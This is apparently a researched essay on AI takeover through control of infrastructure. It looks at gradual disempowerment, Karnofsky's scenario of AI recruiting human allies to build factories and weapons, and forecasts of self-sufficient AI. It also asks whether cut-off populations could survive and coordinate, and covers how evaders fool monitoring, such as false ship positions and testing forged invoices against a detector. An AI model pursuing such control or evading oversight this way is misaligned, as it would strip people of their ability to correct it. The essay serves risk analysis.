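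Rival states are a larger obstacle. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's AI model run its electricity grid. Each would often gain by supplying a country that the other had cut off, as the Soviet Union did by supplying Cuba. Comprehensive control would require the two sides' AI systems to make an agreement that their governments did not want, and to keep it even though breaking it would be profitable. So far, there is much better evidence that copies of one model would coordinate than that rival countries' systems would make and keep such an agreement.

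### What records leave out

Software can only analyse what someone has recorded. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) notes that much of the world's fleet is made up of boats under 15 to 20 metres long, which do not have to carry tracking transponders. Traders can also leave gaps in the records on purpose. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, argues that some aluminium exporters hide their goods' destination by listing it as "unspecified". His method detects unusual trade, which is not proof of fraud, so it does not show how common this concealment is.

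A false record can be more useful to an evader than no record, because a tanker that switches off its transponder attracts the attention of insurers and ports. Raymaker and colleagues describe how the Hyperion, a tanker later sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, instead reported false positions on land near Vladivostok. People at the port could see the ship, but anyone monitoring it remotely would have received a false history of its movements.

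A controller could check such records with satellites, cameras and drones, but it would still need something on the spot to stop the ship. An online provider can cut off a user from anywhere, but stopping a lorry on a mountain track takes a barrier, a patrol or an armed drone, and the controller has to build, fuel and repair the equipment. Until robots can do this work, an AI controller would rely on people at the border, and smugglers could bribe them.

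Evaders can use AI too. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that generative AI can forge electronic documents. If a detector catches 99% of forged invoices, a smuggler with a good copy of it could generate 500 versions of an invoice, test them in private and send one of the roughly five that pass. The controller can make this harder by keeping its detector secret and changing it often. A ship's crew could similarly use software to invent a plausible false route. Raymaker and her co-authors acknowledge that their method misses false positions less than 5 kilometres from the expected ones.

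### What AI decides today

An AI system's power to cut people off depends on both how capable it is and what its operators let it do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between the tools a system has and its permission to use them. A program connected to a power grid might have permission to read the grid's sensors, suggest changes or open switches. Only permission to open switches would let it cause a blackout directly.

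Grid operators use software to forecast demand and schedule power stations, and engineers in control rooms can override it. Some equipment already disconnects people automatically. On 9 August 2019, relays in Great Britain cut off about 1 million customers after the loss of several generators pushed the grid's frequency too low, and engineers restored the supply within an hour. The relays followed a fixed rule that was not designed to punish particular customers.

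AI acts more independently in payments. Banks and card networks use machine learning to block suspicious transactions in a fraction of a second, without human approval. The bank chooses how strict the system is, and its staff can reverse a mistake if the customer complains. But human reviewers usually check possible matches with sanctions lists.

Software directs driverless vehicles and cranes at some container ports. Customs agencies use risk scores to choose which containers to inspect, but officers generally decide whether to seize the goods. No known AI system controls access to energy, computing, logistics and finance together, or has permission to withhold any of them from a whole population.

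According to the essay for MIRI, advanced AI has no off switch, and nobody knows what would happen if a president ordered every AI company to shut down. Taking back control of one port or grid is easier, because its operator only has to disconnect the software from its own equipment, but it still needs staff who can run the equipment without the software.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access and broader permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it manages this pressure carefully. In that state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access for a malfunction or a conflict with human goals to cause a loss of control. They do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is. To reduce the danger, they recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

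### The gradual route to control

Google's data centres show how an AI can go from giving advice to having control. According to the essay for MIRI, DeepMind's AI helped Google cut the energy it used to cool the centres by 40% in 2016. At first the system made recommendations and engineers carried them out. In 2018 Google let it adjust the cooling directly, although engineers could still take over. Google had a good reason to hand over control, so nobody had to seize the equipment.

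Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen across a whole society. As people's work became less necessary, the deliberate ways they steer society, such as voting and choosing what to buy, would also weaken. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

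Several pressures would speed up this change, including the competition between firms that Sabien describes. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers also pay taxes and follow labour laws that do not apply to AI. People might then stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse. For example, a grid operator might no longer be able to find people who could run the grid by hand.

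At first people might lose only relative influence. They could grow richer from investments or government payments while AI made more and more of the important decisions. In the more extreme outcome, they could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent this. A system that faithfully maximised a company's profits could still replace the company's workers and lobby against laws to protect them.

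The paper argues that if people noticed the danger and tried to use the state to stop it, companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so weaken the attempt. But wealthy industries do not always win. Many governments imposed advertising bans and smoking restrictions despite decades of opposition from tobacco companies. Those governments depended on voters and taxpayers, however, and the paper's main concern is that future governments might not. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people would act while governments still needed them.

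Competition may also be too weak to force the handover to AI in some kinds of infrastructure. An investment firm that checks its AI's trades can lose business to one that does not, but a local electricity network usually has no competitor, so it can keep human operators without losing customers. Regulators can also require human operators, as aviation authorities still require two pilots on large airliners. Governments that want cheaper electricity or fear falling behind a rival country could still push for the handover, but they could also choose not to.

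Ownership could also protect people if households and governments owned most of the AI companies, because they could receive the profits and decide what the systems were for. This would help only if ownership was widely shared and the owners could still understand and direct what they owned. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could do this, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. Other AI systems might help supervise, but people would then have to trust those systems.

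Even if the paper is right, gradual dependence on AI would not by itself produce comprehensive control. A country might be unable to run its grid, ports or banks without AI but still buy that AI from several competing suppliers. No single supplier could then cut the country off unless the suppliers merged, came under one government's control or agreed to act together.

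## Could people cut off from these systems survive and resist?

Most people in farming regions could probably stay alive if a controller cut them off from energy, computing, logistics and finance. People in large cities would run short of water within days and of food within weeks. Hardly any society could keep a modern economy running. Resistance would depend on how much the controller still needed people's work, and on whether people could coordinate without phones or the internet.

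Staying alive, keeping an economy running and organising resistance are different tasks, and a society can manage one without the others. A village with its own grain and a well may survive for years, but it can't make insulin. Workers in a hungry city may still be able to stop a port. All three tasks depend on decentralised capacity, which is what households, firms and communities can produce, exchange and communicate without the controlled systems.

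### Food without fertiliser or fuel

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much farms would produce after a worldwide loss of electricity. Some of the team work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. They fitted a statistical model to maps of crop yields, climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then used it to calculate yields with the industrial inputs reduced or removed.

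In the first year farmers still have diesel and some leftover fertiliser and pesticides, but no electric pumps for irrigation. After that they have only manure and working cattle. The four crops in the table supply 57% of the calories people eat.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
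| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The world's diesel stocks would run its farms for about 16 months if nobody else used any, but leftover nitrogen fertiliser equals only about 12% of a year's use, or six weeks' worth.

More than half of people could survive the loss of half the harvest, because they could eat crops that now feed animals. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people eat 55 directly. Animals eat another 36 and return about 4 as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59 in total. The other 9 go mostly to biofuel. If yields fell by 48% and people ate the whole harvest themselves, they would get 52 calories, 12% less than now.

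That is a world average, and it assumes that someone moves the food to the people who need it. Moersdorf and colleagues make the same assumption, since some transport keeps running in their scenario, but whoever controlled logistics could stop it. Their model also leaves out the loss of improved seeds, which probably makes the estimates too low. Some of its results are also odd, such as a predicted rise of more than 10% in rice yields without pesticides.

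The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Once stocks are gone, yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania, and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa loses about 26%, mainly because its farmers use few industrial inputs, and their yields are already low. A separate study, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas of the world*, found the same pattern. Countries that import much of their grain could go hungry even if their own harvests held up.

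People sometimes cite small farms as evidence that the world could feed itself without industry. *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food* (2021), a summary of research by the UN's food agency, FAO, estimates that farms smaller than two hectares produce about 35% of the world's food on 12% of its farmland. Our World in Data puts their share at 32%. *Small-scale farmers and peasants still feed the world* (2022), by the campaign organisation ETC Group, disputes these figures and defends an older estimate of about 70%. Part of the confusion is that family farms, some of them very large, produce around 80% of the world's food by value.

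Even the correct share would be a poor measure of independence. Small farms grow about 80% of China's food, but Chinese farmers use a lot of factory-made fertiliser, and the ALLFED model predicts heavy losses across much of the country. A better measure would be how much food farms could grow with their own seed, manure and labour.

A society that could feed itself might still lose its economy, also because of the labour farming would need. Farms employ more than half of workers in low-income countries but fewer than 2% in the United States. Without tractors, many Americans would have to leave other jobs to plant and harvest by hand. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one working animal for every five hectares, but they note that modern cattle are not bred for this work.

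### Electricity at home

Household solar panels can outlast any stock of fuel. A panel usually works for 25 years or more, although the inverter, which turns its output into mains electricity, often needs replacing after 10 to 15. A 100-watt panel with five hours of strong sun produces half a kilowatt-hour a day, enough for lights, phones and a radio. An efficient fridge needs roughly twice as much.

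In rich countries, most of this capacity would stop working if the grid went down. About a third of Australian homes have rooftop solar, for example, but a standard inverter shuts down when the grid fails to avoid electrocuting repair crews. Only homes with a battery or a special inverter keep their power.

Poorer countries have more equipment that works without a grid. Nigeria had about 22 million small petrol generators, with roughly eight times the capacity of the national grid, according to a 2019 report by the consultancy Dalberg and the Access to Energy Institute. These generators would stop within days or weeks if fuel were cut off. Many African households instead buy solar kits in instalments, and the seller can lock a kit remotely if the customer stops paying. Whoever controlled payments and phone networks could therefore shut off these households' solar power too.

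Some owners have already lost the use of their equipment in a commercial dispute. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, where another firm had the exclusive right to sell them. Their screens displayed a message that the devices were not allowed there.

Replacements would also be hard to find. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. A country cut off from China could keep its existing panels running for years but could not easily add more.

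### Trade without banks

People who trust one another can trade without banks for longer than they can live without fuel. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for six months in 1970, people paid with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and retail trade carried on much as before. The economist Antoin Murphy found that the system worked because shopkeepers and publicans knew which customers could be trusted to pay.

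But everyone expected the Irish banks to reopen and settle the cheques, and coins and notes still circulated. Barter clubs in Argentina had less to rely on. They grew to perhaps 2.5 million members during the 2002 financial crisis, using paper credits they printed themselves. Forgers copied the credits, prices in the clubs soared, and most clubs collapsed within about a year. Food had also been hard for members to get because few of them were farmers.

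Cash would help at first. Shoppers in the euro area made 52% of their in-store payments in cash in 2024, while Swedes used it for about one purchase in ten. The European Central Bank notes that authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 per person at home, enough for about three days. After that, cash can keep circulating as long as sellers have goods and still accept it.

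People in poor countries have far more practice at trading outside official systems. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that 61% of the world's workers, about two billion people, had informal jobs, which lack legal or social protection. The share was 86% in Africa and 25% in Europe and Central Asia. However, a controller could still reach some informal workers. Kenyan market traders, for example, often take payment by phone, and one company, Safaricom, handles about 90% of the country's mobile money.

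These methods suit simple trades better than complex ones. A baker can sell bread on credit to neighbours, but a factory that buys parts from a hundred strangers needs a way to make payments and get insurance. Domestic producers would also lose electricity and payment services, so even a society that fed itself would probably lose most of its industry.

### A city after the grid and payments stop

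If a city of one million people in a rich country lost its electricity and payment networks on the same day, water would be the most urgent problem, because people die after about three days without it but can survive for weeks without food.

Suppose the city's tanks hold one day's supply, a common amount, and the city normally uses 200 litres per person a day, including 40 that leak from faulty pipes. Aid agencies treat 15 litres per person a day as the minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. If everyone used only that much but the pipes kept leaking 40 litres, the water would last about four days. If engineers shut the pipes and people collected water at the tanks, it would last 13 days. If everyone filled their baths on the first evening, the tanks could be empty by morning.

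The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, has estimated that if lorries stopped running, filling stations would start running dry in one or two days and shops would be seriously short of food in about three. The group has an interest in making lorries look indispensable, but events in Britain support its fuel estimate. In September 2000, hauliers and farmers blocked refineries and depots, and most of the country's filling stations ran out of fuel within a week.

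People also keep some food at home. Sweden advises households to keep at least a week's supply, and Germany advises ten days. The table is based on shops holding three days' food and on the optimistic assumption that every household has followed the Swedish advice.

| Supply | At normal use | With rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated water | 1 day | 4 days through the pipes, or 13 from the tanks |
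| Food in shops and homes | 10 days | 20 days on half rations |
| Petrol at filling stations | 1–2 days | 10–20 days at a tenth of normal use |

Some of these stocks would be hard to use. Filling stations need electricity to pump petrol out of their underground tanks. Without power, a closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours, and a full freezer for about two days. A 2011 study for the German parliament concluded that the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies after only a few days of a large blackout.

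The city would need little from outside to stay alive. A daily ration of 2,100 calories is about 600 grams of grain, so a million people need 600 tonnes a day, or 30 lorry loads. On round trips of 200 kilometres, the lorries would burn about 2,100 litres of diesel in total, or 13 barrels. Grain is often available, since the world's cereal stocks equal about 30% of a year's use, or three to four months' supply. But a controller could easily spot and stop 30 lorries. It would have more trouble stopping 20,000 cyclists carrying 30 kilograms each, though they could only reach farms near the city.

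People in a poor country's cities would notice the loss less at first, because more of them have wells, generators and cash, and they are used to power cuts. But poor households can afford to store less food, and dirty water would spread disease quickly in crowded districts.

People in Mariupol, Ukraine, were cut off in a similar way in 2022. Russian forces surrounded the city, and by early March its roughly 430,000 people had lost electricity, running water, heating and phone service. Residents melted snow, drained radiators for water and cooked over fires in their courtyards. Many survived for weeks and then fled. Thousands died, but shelling and fighting killed so many that nobody can say how many died from the loss of services.

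### What rulers need from the ruled

The best-known theory of counter-leverage, the harm that people who are cut off can do to the controller, comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Sharp argued that rulers need other people's obedience, skills and knowledge, because no ruler can personally collect taxes, run railways or guard prisons. People obey out of habit, fear or self-interest, among other reasons, and they can stop. If enough people stop obeying, the ruler also loses the power to punish, because punishment depends on police officers and soldiers following orders.

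The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied major campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to less than 34% since 2010. One explanation Chenoweth gives is that movements now rely more on street protests and less on strikes, which do more damage to a government.

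Sharp's theory has a gap, because a ruler may not need the particular people it is harming. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid war reparations. German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and at first the occupiers got little coal. France then brought in its own railway workers and gradually got the trains running. The German government supported the strikers by printing money, which made its disastrous inflation worse, and it called off the resistance in September.

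The Ruhr strikers lost partly because the occupier could replace them and partly because someone had to keep feeding them. Both problems would be worse under comprehensive control. If power stations could run for a month without the strikers but the strikers had food for only two weeks, the strike would fail even if the controller could never replace them.

The strikers would do better if they could stop something the controller needs every day. A small group can sometimes do this, as the British fuel protesters did in 2000. Sabotage can be faster, and the damage can last. Moersdorf and colleagues note that a large power transformer, often custom-built, takes 12 to 24 months to replace. But wrecking the grid would also cut off electricity to the saboteurs' own neighbours, and the controller might keep its data centres running on private power stations.

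People can peacefully block new infrastructure by opposing its permits, but mostly before a controller has taken over. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition in the United States, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects in about two years. This works because companies obey planning boards and courts. A controller that could ignore them would need only land, equipment and workers to build.

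### How long would an AI-run economy need people?

Today's AI systems depend on a very large number of workers, who mine quartz, make chips, repair cables and run power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a debate in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She says that nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to find the real number.

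If the controller needed 30 million workers, they would be less than 1% of the world's workforce. The controller could keep them and their families supplied while cutting off nearly everyone else. Leverage against the controller would then belong to those engineers, miners and technicians, who would have to risk their own food and electricity to help strangers. A country where none of them lived would have almost no leverage.

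Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this dependence will last. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories, mines and power stations to keep growing in number if every human died. In a January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that such AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

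Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, and AI companies are improving software quickly. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, so there would be robots to run better software. Lee thinks the hardware is also a problem. Robot hands lack the human hand's sense of touch, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is too expensive to maintain. He points out that a delivery robot that seemed close to success six years ago is still not common, even though it only had to carry food along pavements.

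Lee also doubts that AI systems would know everything they needed. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what those workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these skills, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error.

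Lee's estimate should not reassure people much, because a controller could rule people long before it could do without them. He expects that a decade or more before an AI is fully self-sufficient, it could run a whole society by instructing workers through earpieces and watching through head-mounted cameras. He hopes people would refuse. He thinks the AI would still need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of many jobs has to happen in a particular place, such as a mine in Chile.

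The number of workers an AI needs matters because a smaller workforce is easier to control. Ten million workers in many countries are hard to watch and replace, and some would probably refuse to cooperate. Cotra warns that an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people could rely on coercion or willing defectors. Workers could therefore lose their leverage over the AI well before it stops needing them entirely.

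Holden Karnofsky responds to a simpler version of the argument, that people could just unplug the servers. In his Cold Takes post, AI systems recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. The systems then build factories and weapons there until governments hesitate to attack. The AI would also need these allies, at least at first, and any of them could report it. The scenario works only if the AI can find enough helpers who stay loyal or afraid.

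### Coordinating without the internet

Workers who want to strike need to know that others will join them. Suppose a controller can replace 1,000 workers but not 100,000. A worker who walks out alone would lose everything and be replaced, so even people who all want to strike may stay at work until they can agree on a date. The controller can therefore prevent a strike by cutting their communications, even if they all still want one.

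Governments already cut people off from the internet often. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since the group began counting in 2016. Of these, 64 were linked to protests and 125 to armed conflict. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) adds that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year.

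Iran has gone furthest in cutting off communications. During mass protests on 8 January 2026, its government stopped almost all internet traffic in a little over two hours, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). At first it also cut landlines and the national network, which normally keeps Iranian websites working when foreign ones are unreachable. A second shutdown, which began as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, lasted from 1 March to 26 May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that only about 1% of the usual number of Iranian devices were visible from abroad at the lowest point.

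Iran could do this because nearly all of its foreign internet traffic passes through one state company. But a total blackout also hurts the government that orders it, since banks, hospitals and ministries need networks too. Iran's national network reduces that harm by keeping essential services online while the foreign internet is off. Broadband Breakfast's *Internet Shutdowns Becoming Routine for Authoritarian Regimes, Panel Says* (2026) reports panelists saying that governments are also starting to disconnect individual SIM cards and use whitelists. A controller could use these tools to cut off strikers and leave everyone else connected.

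The January blackout made it hard for Iranians to check what was happening. The activist Mehdi Mahmoudian, quoted in Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026), said he could no longer verify information or pass on testimony. The protests ended within weeks, but security forces had killed thousands of people, so the blackout alone can't explain the defeat.

People tried several ways around the shutdowns:

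- Virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise traffic as something the censor allows, helped when some traffic still got through. In June 2025 Iran cut its international traffic by about 90%, and Aceto and colleagues report that millions of people kept partial access. VPNs do little in a complete blackout.
- Satellite internet was one of the few ways to get news out of Iran in January 2026. But the authorities jammed Starlink's signals, searched homes for terminals and threatened users with up to ten years in prison, according to van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran’s Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*. A terminal can also cost about $2,000. Governments and armed groups cut off satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four the year before.
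- Mesh apps pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without any network. Protesters in Nepal used one called BitChat in 2025, as *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) notes, and Ullekh (2026), in *CJP Protests*, describes students in Delhi using several when the internet went off.

Mesh apps work best in crowds. Bluetooth usually reaches a few tens of metres. If 1% of the people in a district of 10,000 per square kilometre have the app, they are about 100 metres apart on average, and most messages reach no one. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the same 1% are about 10 metres apart, and messages can cross the crowd in seconds. So the apps can help people who have already gathered, but they are much worse for telling a whole city where to gather. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* also notes that Bridgefy, an older app, failed under heavy traffic at protests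 and did not keep its users anonymous.

Radio reaches much further. One transmitter can cover a city, and listeners need only a cheap set and batteries. People in Spain and Portugal rushed to buy both during the blackout of April 2025. But broadcasts go one way, and the authorities can find the transmitter or jam its signal. Small radios that send text, such as Meshtastic devices, let people reply over several kilometres, but few people own one.

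Shutting down communications can also backfire. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in 2014 that when Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones in January 2011, people went outside to find out what was happening, and protests spread from one central square to many neighbourhoods. In Nepal, a ban on social media helped set off the protests that brought down the government in September 2025.

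People can organise a large protest without the internet, as they did in Sudan in 2019. After soldiers killed more than 100 protesters in Khartoum that June, the military government shut down the internet for five weeks. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) cites research showing that people fell back on text messages and ordinary calls, and that mesh apps did not catch on. Neighbourhood committees that had formed before the shutdown went door to door and handed out leaflets. On 30 June huge crowds marched in Khartoum and other cities, and within a week the generals agreed to share power with civilians, although they took it back in a coup in 2021. Someone who controlled the phone network would have cut the calls and texts too, but the committees could still have agreed on a date in person.
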